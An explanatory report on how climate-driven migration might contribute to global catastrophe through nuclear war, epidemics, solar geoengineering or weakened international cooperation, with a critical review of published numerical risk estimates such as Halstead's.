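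### War between nuclear-armed states

In this scenario, climate hazards push people across a border, the receiving state blames its neighbour or sends in troops, and the dispute grows into a war between states with nuclear weapons. One of them uses a nuclear weapon, and smoke from burning cities cools the planet and ruins harvests far away.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War*, provide the most systematic account of how a nuclear war could begin. They separate wars that a state starts knowingly from wars that it starts because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack:

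$$\lambda_{NW} = \lambda_T P_T + \lambda_F P_F$$

Here *λ_NW* is the yearly rate of nuclear wars. *λ_T* is the rate of events that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and *P_T* is the chance that such an event does. *λ_F* and *P_F* are the corresponding figures for false beliefs of attack. The first part of the model has six pathways, because a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting can each escalate deliberately or by accident. The other eight pathways involve false alarms or a nuclear explosion that no state ordered as an attack, such as an accident or an act of terrorism.

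The model comes with a list of 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. Beard and colleagues note that these include precedents for 12 of the 14 pathways. Baum and colleagues decline to turn the list into a probability because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. According to some accounts, its commander ordered the crew to ready the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. According to other accounts, the submarine was never close to firing.

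The model starts from wars, crises and false alarms, whatever caused them, so migration can raise the risk of nuclear war only by making these events more common or more likely to escalate. If migration made one kind of crisis 10% more frequent and each such crisis 10% more likely to end in nuclear war, the risk from those crises would rise by 21%. If they accounted for a tenth of the total risk, the total would rise by about 2%.

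People most often expect climate-driven migration to cause conflict in South Asia. In King and colleagues' assessment, Pradeep Chauhan, a retired Indian vice-admiral, imagines drought in Afghanistan and Pakistan and floods in Bangladesh sending large numbers of people into India, where they strain crowded coastal cities and destabilise eastern districts in which Maoist rebels are already fighting the state. His scenario ends with the government tempted to use the army against the rebels, not with a war between states. In the same assessment, Muniruzzaman goes a little further, saying that resistance to migrants at a border could lead to conflict between groups and potentially between states.

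Each step has some support. Bangladeshis have moved to India for generations, and the influx of refugees in 1971 helped cause a war between India and Pakistan, neither of which had nuclear weapons then. Both had them when they fought the Kargil war in 1999 and again for four days in May 2025. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a nuclear war between the two countries could kill from about 250 million to 2.5 billion people, depending on the number and size of the weapons. The famine would result from smoke cooling the climate, and other scientists doubt that enough smoke would rise high enough to cause that much cooling.

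A crisis over migrants from Bangladesh to India would become a nuclear crisis only if Pakistan or China chose to join it. Most of the people who might cross into India would come from Bangladesh, which has no nuclear weapons. India's nuclear-armed rivals are Pakistan and China, and very few people can cross either of those borders to settle. The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 followed an attack in which gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and had nothing to do with migrants. Pakistan and Afghanistan also fought along their border in October 2025, but mainly over militants, and Afghanistan has no nuclear weapons.

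Climate change could also lead to the same war more directly, through disputes over water that involve no migration. In King and colleagues' assessment, the analyst Sarang Shidore found little support for the idea that scarcity leads states to fight over rivers, and named the Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan as an example of cooperation in bad times. But India suspended the treaty in April 2025, after the attack in Kashmir, and Pakistan declared that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war.

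Migration inside Pakistan may be a more plausible contributor than migration across its borders. If the Indus valley became harder to farm, millions of people might move to Karachi and other cities, and a government that lost control of those cities might also lose control of some of its weapons. But Karachi has absorbed refugees from India and migrants from the northwest for decades, and although ethnic violence there has killed thousands of people, the army has kept control of both the state and the weapons.

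### Epidemics

Displaced people often live in crowded places with poor sanitation, which King and colleagues identify as a way for disease to cross borders. If disorder also closes clinics, fewer people get vaccines. If it stops doctors from testing patients and reporting unusual cases, a new disease could spread widely before anyone notices.

The link between crowding and disease is well established. Cholera spread through refugee camps in India in 1971 and around Goma in 1994. Even in Singapore, a rich and orderly state, more than nine in ten of the Covid-19 cases recorded in 2020 were among migrant workers, most of whom lived in packed dormitories.

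Syria's vaccination rate fell sharply as health services broke down during the war, and in 2013 polio returned after an absence of more than a decade. It paralysed 36 children and reached Iraq. Health agencies then vaccinated more than 25 million children across the region and stopped the outbreak.

Lost surveillance was a problem when Ebola broke out in eastern Congo in 2018, during a conflict that had displaced huge numbers of people. Armed groups attacked clinics and killed health workers, some families hid their sick, and about 2,300 people died of Ebola over two years. Many people crossed the border with Uganda every day, but only a handful of cases spread there.

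These outbreaks caused great suffering, but they involved diseases that clean water, vaccines or careful isolation can stop. To kill a tenth of humanity, a disease would have to spread easily among healthy people in cities with good hospitals. Covid-19 did spread that way, and airline passengers carried it round the world within weeks, much faster than refugees on foot could have. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, or 0.2% of humanity. Even the influenza of 1918 killed only between 1% and 5%. Crowded army camps and troopships helped to spread it, so war and crowding can make a pandemic worse, but the people being moved were soldiers, not migrants.

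A disease engineered to be more lethal could be worse than any of these, which is presumably why Kemp and colleagues put high-security laboratories on their map. Disorder near such a laboratory, whatever its cause, could lead to an accident or a theft. Kemp and colleagues generally link climate change to epidemics through changes in where diseases spread and how often they pass from animals to people, neither of which requires anyone to migrate.

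### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the planet. Researchers most often discuss stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft spray tiny particles high in the atmosphere. The particles fall out within a year or two, so the spraying has to continue. Instability could make it dangerous if a government under pressure started it alone or a collapse stopped it.

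The Delhi games are the nearest thing to evidence about a government starting geoengineering alone. Players weighed its dangers against those of failing states, isolation and shortages of food and water. Schkoda and colleagues noticed that geoengineering began to look attractive around the time players were tiring of giving aid. In the first game, the United States went ahead despite protests from Russia and Southwest Asia, which lacked the power to stop it. The rules gave each turn of geoengineering a 5% chance of going wrong, or about one in three over eight turns. The designers chose the 5% figure, so it is not an estimate of the real technology's risk.

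A country could probably afford stratospheric aerosol injection. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year in its first 15 years, less than many countries spend on their air forces. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons containing small amounts of sulphur dioxide over Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. Stardust, a better-funded company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop the technology.

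King and colleagues warn that one state's decision to spray could cause conflict. If India's monsoon failed in the year after China began spraying, many Indians would blame China, and scientists might be unable to say whether they were right. This would link geoengineering to nuclear war. A government is more likely to start spraying because of heat and failed harvests at home than because of migrants. But cooling would also reduce the number of people who needed to leave, and a leader who feared migration might well see that as a reason to spray.

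The second danger is termination shock. Greenhouse gases would go on accumulating while the particles hid their effect. If spraying stopped, most of the hidden warming would return within a decade or two, much faster than farmers and ecosystems could adjust. *Double Catastrophe*, a 2013 paper by Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra, describes a war or pandemic that wrecks the societies doing the spraying, so that the survivors face rapid warming when they are least able to cope.

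Aaron Tang and Luke Kemp took up this idea in 2021. In Kemp and colleagues' summary, aerosol injection could improve the typical outcome compared with unchecked warming but make the worst outcome worse. They call this a latent risk, one that lies dormant until conditions change. Tang and Kemp thought a small, well-coordinated programme would carry very little latent risk, while heavy reliance on spraying would carry a great deal.

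Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock would be fairly easy to prevent. The particles linger, so countries would have some months to restart spraying before temperatures rose much. Spare aircraft are cheap compared with the damage, and any country that could afford them would have a strong reason to take over. Spraying would therefore stop for good only if every capable country were out of action.

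This largely rules out instability in a receiving country as the cause. Riots or a coup might end one government's programme, but others could still replace it. A disaster large enough to stop them all would already be a global catastrophe, and the returning heat would make it worse. Losing geoengineering could therefore make it much harder to recover from a catastrophe that humanity would otherwise survive fairly well, but it does not explain well how a migration crisis would become a catastrophe.

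### Loss of international cooperation

On the last route, the arrival of migrants, or fear of it, brings nationalist governments to power in influential countries. Those governments spend less on aid, withdraw from climate agreements and stop sharing information about pathogens and weapons. Emissions, pandemics and new weapons then become harder to control, so the risk of several catastrophes rises at once.

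In their conclusions on the Delhi exercise, Schkoda and colleagues list nationalism in developed countries as the most prominent finding and large-scale migration as the second. Participants in the next day's discussions thought that migration, together with energy, security and climate pressures, could break up the European Union.

One mechanism is that spending on refugees at home can reduce aid abroad. International rules let donor countries count the cost of supporting refugees at home during their first year as foreign aid. In 2023 Britain spent 28% of its aid budget on refugees and asylum seekers in Britain, money that would otherwise have been available for clinics or flood defences abroad. Players in the games faced a similar choice when their countries received migrants, between supporting the new arrivals and meeting their commitments overseas.

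The largest recent withdrawals from international cooperation are harder to attribute to migration. In January 2025 Donald Trump, who had again campaigned on immigration, ordered the United States to leave both the Paris climate agreement and the WHO. But he gave other reasons, chiefly cost and the WHO's handling of Covid-19, and he had tried to leave both during his first term. Britain announced in 2025 that it would cut aid to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 after relations had broken down over Ukraine.

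A government can also be strict about migrants and still cooperate on other issues. Denmark has strict immigration laws, but it also has a legal target to cut its emissions to 70% below 1990 levels by 2030, and it has met the UN's foreign aid target since the 1970s. Other countries may also keep cooperating when one withdraws. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, although the United States took no part.

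International cooperation on emissions may also matter less than it once did. Beard and colleagues argue that cutting emissions usually benefits the country that does it, because air pollution falls and renewable energy has become cheap. If so, a nationalist government has selfish reasons to build solar farms, and climate policy could continue through a decade of poor international relations.

The same reasoning does not apply to dangerous technologies, because one country's careless laboratory can start a global pandemic however careful its neighbours are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, on whom Beard and colleagues draw, argues that the world is vulnerable to any technology that lets small groups cause mass destruction, because it has little capacity for global governance. Weaker international cooperation would increase this vulnerability, but by how much is a matter of judgement, since nobody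 has measured how far existing agreements reduce the risk.

### How far each route depends on migration

Researchers who write about climate change and instability often mean conflict or hunger rather than migration, so readers interested in receiving areas have to check what each study covers.

| Route | Where researchers name migration | What else could start it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | King and colleagues, as a source of disorder in India and tension at borders. Baum and colleagues start from any war, crisis or false alarm | Territorial disputes, terrorism, rivers, technical faults |
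| Epidemics | King and colleagues, for poor sanitation among displaced people. Kemp and colleagues stress the effects of climate on disease | Civil war, poverty, air travel, laboratory accidents |
| Solar geoengineering | Schkoda and colleagues, as one pressure on the players who chose it | Heat, failed harvests, a war or pandemic that stops it |
| Loss of cooperation | Schkoda and colleagues and King and colleagues, as a main cause | Recession, rivalry between great powers, distrust of international bodies |

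In the first three routes, almost any source of serious instability could have the same effect as migration. Migration adds to the risk if it adds to the instability, but its share of the risk can be no larger than its share of the relevant crises, most of which have had other causes.

Migration is one of the few ways a drought in a poor country with a weak government can affect politics in Washington or Paris. Food prices, terrorism and disease are others, but the arrival of foreigners, or the expectation of it, has an unusual power to change how people in rich countries vote. That could weaken international cooperation, but nobody has tested whether a government elected on the issue of immigration cooperates less on pandemics or arms control than it otherwise would have.

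Closing borders may not break the chain. In the Delhi games, players who closed their borders usually cut aid as well. Unrest in the poorer regions then continued and, under the rules, kept producing migrants.

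## Numerical estimates of the risk by researchers

A few researchers have estimated the risk numerically. Most belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with limited money and time. They mostly estimate the risk of existential catastrophe, not of the death of a tenth of humanity, and their figures cover climate change as a whole. None gives a separate figure for migration, so estimating its share requires looking at how each researcher reached the total.

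### Who has given a number

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 1,000. The estimate covers the direct risk of warming so extreme that civilisation never recovers, but not the risk of a war that climate change made more likely. In a 2024 lecture he judged that the risk had fallen since he wrote the book.

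The careers charity 80,000 Hours guesses in *Climate change* that the chance of warming directly causing human extinction is below 1 in 1,000,000, and that warming's contribution to other existential risks is something like 1 in 10,000. An earlier version of the article gave 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The charity gets the indirect figure by multiplying the direct one by a guess, which used to be about ten and is now about a hundred. It is hard to see why the indirect risk should be calculated from the direct one, since the temperature at which people could no longer survive has little bearing on whether migration leads to war.

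The most detailed estimate is in Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2023), a report of more than 400 pages. His best guess for the indirect risk is 1 in 100,000, and he finds it hard to get an estimate above 1 in 1,000.

| Estimate | What it covers | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from climate change itself | Next 100 years | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 80,000 Hours, direct | Human extinction | Not stated | Below 1 in 1,000,000 |
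| 80,000 Hours, indirect | Contribution to other existential risks | Not stated | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Halstead, direct | Human extinction | All time | At most about 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead, indirect | Existential catastrophe through great-power war | Mainly this century | 1 in 100,000 (pessimistic: 1 in 1,000) |

Ord's direct estimate is a thousand times higher than that of 80,000 Hours, partly because he allowed more for extreme warming and mechanisms nobody has thought of. The estimates share sources. Halstead commented on the 80,000 Hours article, three of its other reviewers commented on his report, and he draws on Ord's numbers. Most of the 19 reviewers Halstead thanks work on climate, food or economics, and Cullen Hendrix appears to be the only specialist in armed conflict.

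Halstead does not seem to have revised his figures. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, a 2025 article, repeats them unchanged. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large forecasting tournament with questions on AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, but none of its headline questions was about climate change.

### How Halstead's model works

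Halstead argues that the direct effects of climate change fall far short of extinction, and that the main indirect effect large enough to matter is a war between great powers. The danger of such a war comes more from the weapons that rival states would race to build than from the fighting. Ord puts total existential risk this century at about 17% and thinks it would be around a tenth lower without great-power war, which implies that such wars add more than one percentage point. Stephen Clare modelled the question separately and puts their contribution at 1% to 2%. Nearly all of that contribution comes from engineered pathogens, AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and weapons not yet invented.

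Halstead sees little connection between climate change and United States disputes with China over Taiwan or with Russia over Ukraine and NATO. He therefore attributes all the climate-related risk to wars between India and Pakistan and between India and China. War between India and Pakistan matters more, because about 40% of workers in each country are in farming and both countries are already hot.

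For that pair of countries, the calculation amounts to

$$R = W \times s \times f \times c$$

*W* is the existential risk from great-power war this century, and *s* is the share of it that comes from India and Pakistan. *f* is the share of the risk of war between them that comes from civil conflict, and *c* is the share of civil conflict that comes from climate change.

In his pessimistic case, Halstead sets *c* at a third and *f* at 20%. He assumes that conflict between India and Pakistan accounts for 10% of the AI risk that great-power war creates, 30% of the biological risk and 20% of the risk from other technologies. Weighting these by Ord's figures for each technology gives an *s* of about 16%. With *W* at 1.5%, the result is

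$$R = 0.015 \times 0.16 \times 0.20 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.00016$$

or about 1 in 6,000. Halstead's own pessimistic figure is 1 in 1,000. He says that these are only some of his assumptions, so the rest of the difference must come from others, perhaps the risk from India and China or a higher value of *W*.

### Where migration enters the model

Halstead does not list a separate assumption for migration. He names it as one of four ways climate change could lead to war, alongside water disputes, economic losses and civil conflict.

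Climate migration could raise the risk if refugees crossing a border lead to a dispute between the two states. Idean Salehyan's 2008 study found that, for two neighbouring states that were not democracies and had no civil war, 100,000 refugees raised the chance of a military dispute from about 1.2% to about 2.2%. But Halstead expects very few climate migrants to cross between India and Pakistan.

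On the other route, migration inside a country contributes to civil conflict, which makes war with a neighbour more likely. This effect is only part of *c*, which also includes failed harvests, heat and the other ways climate change affects civil conflict. If migration accounted for a fifth of *c*, Halstead's best guess would imply a risk from migration of about 1 in 500,000. He expects the effect to be small partly because the estimates he reviews suggest that climate change would raise internal migration by only about 10%, though he thinks that figure could be far too high or far too low.

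### Checking the assumptions

A 2019 survey of specialists, which Halstead cites, gives some check on *c* and *f*. Most respondents thought that climate had accounted for around 10% of the risk of civil conflict so far, so a third is a generous allowance for a hotter future.

The 20% for *f* is less pessimistic than it looks. Kristian Gleditsch, Salehyan and Kenneth Schultz found in 2008 that a civil war in one state raised the chance of a military dispute with another by 50% to 80%. If India or Pakistan had a civil conflict half of the time, that would make civil conflict responsible for 20% to 29% of their disputes, and both have had insurgencies for much of their history. (Most disputes stop well short of war, so the comparison is loose.)

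Halstead's decision to leave out every pair of great powers except India and Pakistan matters much more, because it omits any effect of migration through politics in rich countries. In his pessimistic case, wars other than those between India and Pakistan still account for about five-sixths of *W*, or 1.25 percentage points. If the politics of migration made those wars 1% more likely, the added risk would be 1 in 8,000, more than ten times his best guess for climate change as a whole. Nobody can show that 1% is right, and the true effect might be zero, but the evidence on elections does not rule it out.

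Halstead's figure for climate change also depends on how dangerous people think AI is, because Ord attributes most existential risk to AI. Someone who thinks AI is half as dangerous as Ord did in 2020 should lower the climate figure too, even if their view of migration has not changed.

### Losing a tenth of humanity

In *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, Kemp objects that existing definitions of "existential" are not useful for assessments of this kind. The definition does affect the estimates. Nuclear war contributes little to Clare's total because it would probably leave survivors, but it is one of the most likely ways for a tenth of humanity to die.

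80,000 Hours guesses that even in the worst 1% of climate scenarios, premature deaths are extremely unlikely to exceed a billion and would probably come gradually over about a century. It thinks the indirect threat, for example from a war, is greater, but gives no number for it.

The 2022 tournament's superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave a median chance of 4% that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. If India and Pakistan account for a fifth of that risk, which is only a guess, and Halstead's pessimistic shares for civil conflict and climate change are right, climate change would add a risk of about 1 in 1,900. This crude estimate is roughly three times the 1 in 6,000 above, and migration would again account for only part of it.

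### The four steps in numbers

Halstead's model works backwards from war, whereas the argument about receiving areas proceeds forwards through four steps. Multiplying the steps' probabilities shows which ones matter most. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| Step | Probability, if the earlier steps happen | Could it be ten times higher? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate hazards move very large numbers of people this century | 80% | No |
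| Many of them arrive in a place whose instability could endanger the world | 25% | No |
| Their arrival causes serious instability that would not otherwise have happened | 5% | Yes |
| That instability causes a global catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened | 0.5% | Yes |

Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. If either of the last two were ten times higher, the result would be 1 in 2,000, and if both were, 1 in 200. The first probability can rise by at most a quarter and the second at most fourfold, so better projections of how many people will move would change the estimate much less than better evidence on what happens after they arrive. Researchers have nevertheless put a great deal of effort into those projections.

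The calculation should include only instability that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose the receiving country has a 20% chance of serious instability without the migrants and a 25% chance with them. Only the extra five percentage points count. Using the full 25% would give a risk of 1 in 4,000, which is five times too high because it includes coups and riots that would have happened anyway.

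An estimate of migration's effect should also compare a world where people migrate with one that has the same droughts and floods but where people stay where they are. Some of those people would be hungry and angry at home, so migration could lower the risk. Halstead's *c* instead compares a warming world with one that is not warming.

Multiplying average probabilities also gives the wrong overall risk when the steps are correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a bad century, with poor growth and hostile great powers. The third step has a probability of 32% in a bad century and 2% in an ordinary one, and the fourth has a probability of 4.1% and 0.1% respectively. The averages are still 5% and 0.5%, but the overall risk is about 1 in 3,800, more than five times the result of multiplying the averages, and nearly all of it comes from the bad century.

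Correlation between places can also lower the risk. Suppose half of the receiving places are fragile and unimportant to the rest of the world, with probabilities of 9% and 0.1% for the last two steps, and the other half are stable and powerful, with probabilities of 1% and 0.9%. The averages are the same, but the risk falls to about 1 in 56,000. Both patterns are plausible, so an estimate that multiplies four averages could easily be several times too high or too low.

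### Closed borders

Wealthy states can close their borders, at least for some years, as Europe did after 2015. This is one reason to think the risk is small, and a good argument against the expectation that hundreds of millions of people will overwhelm Europe.

Closing borders is a weaker answer to the other versions of the argument. India, for example, cannot close a border against people from its own river deltas, and closing the routes to Europe did not reduce support for the far right in Germany. People concerned about politics and cooperation worry about the government that closes the border and what else it does.

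Their case also has gaps. Climate migrants would rarely bring an exile army like the one in Zaire, and nobody has measured the harm to cooperation.

### Direct risks as a guide to indirect ones

Halstead argues that problems with greater direct risks generally also have greater indirect effects. If biotechnology let many groups make weapons of mass destruction, for example, the effects on trade and politics would be enormous even if nobody used the weapons. On this view, adding indirect effects to the comparison should not move climate change above pandemics or AI.

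Halstead's own report contains a large exception to the rule. He says that great-power war would not itself cause a global catastrophe, but he attributes more than a percentage point of existential risk to it. A problem with a small direct risk can have a large indirect one if it makes many other dangers worse. Whether climate migration is such a problem depends on evidence about migration, not on the rule.

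A related argument is that if climate change added as much as one percentage point to existential risk by making societies less stable, then so would badly priced water, the drug war and dozens of other policy failures, and the total would be absurdly high. This is a useful check on large claims, but contributions can overlap. If a war needs both a migration crisis and a reckless leader, removing either would prevent it, so the full risk of that war is counted under both causes and the shares can add up to more than 100%. The argument is also weak against a contribution of 1 in 10,000, since a hundred of those would add only one percentage point.

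### How far to trust a small probability

Halstead warns that numbers can give false precision and that there is essentially no literature on many of the quantities he needs. He gives estimates anyway because they show exactly where people disagree. This is a fair reason, since the objections above would be hard to state without his model. His estimate of 1 in 100,000 is misleading, however, if readers treat it as a measurement.

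In 2010 Ord and two colleagues pointed out that when an argument yields a very small probability, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than the answer it gives. If *q* is the chance that the model is badly wrong, then

$$P = (1-q)\,P_{\text{model}} + q\,P_{\text{wrong}}$$

Suppose the model puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, but there is a 10% chance that it is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 9,000, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of error. The formula shows that 1 in 100,000 is a reasonable overall estimate only for someone very confident in the model. It does not supply a better estimate, because *q* and *P*<sub>wrong</sub> are guesses too.

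80,000 Hours' *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) replies that models of AI or pandemic risk could also be wrong, and that scientists understand the climate better than either, so uncertainty is no special reason to worry about climate change. This is persuasive about temperatures, but the most uncertain steps here concern how voters, governments and armies behave, and understanding the atmosphere does not help much with predicting that.

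However, low confidence in an estimate is not evidence that the risk is high. Models leave out some factors that would lower the estimate, such as the money migrants send home. If the evidence is too weak to support an estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is also too weak to support an estimate of 1 in 100.

### Whether reducing migration is the best way to lower the risk

Reducing the pressure to migrate may not be the best response, even if the risk is fairly large. 80,000 Hours and Halstead both ask what one more person or dollar would achieve, given what others already spend. The world spends more than a trillion dollars a year on climate change. 80,000 Hours thinks that tackling a threat directly is usually better than tackling one of its distant causes, especially one that already gets a lot of money. Halstead would rather people work on relations between India and Pakistan, or between the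 United States and China.

In a hypothetical example, spending $10 billion on helping farmers stay where they are removes 1% of a 1 in 20,000 risk, while spending $10 million on crisis communication between India and Pakistan removes 0.1% of a 1 in 1,000 risk. The second programme would lower the risk by twice as much for a thousandth of the money. Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors, has tried to estimate the cost-effectiveness of work on great-power conflict so that donors can compare it with other causes.

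80,000 Hours accepts that the preference for direct work is only a rule of thumb. It fails if the direct work achieves nothing, which may be true of Kashmir, where diplomats have been trying to settle the dispute since 1947. 80,000 Hours also accepts that an indirect cause deserves more attention when it worsens many problems at once, but doubts that this applies to climate change because there are few ways for humanity to go extinct. That reasoning is less convincing for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which could happen in more ways.

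Groundswell's average projection of migration is 54% lower with low emissions. If the risk fell in proportion, it would go from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 43,000. Preventing heat deaths and lost harvests is a much stronger reason to cut emissions, and this reduction in risk alone would be a poor return on the cost of decarbonising the world economy.

Other measures, such as disarming exiles, settling land rights and replacing identity papers that families lost in a flood, can make migration less dangerous without reducing it.
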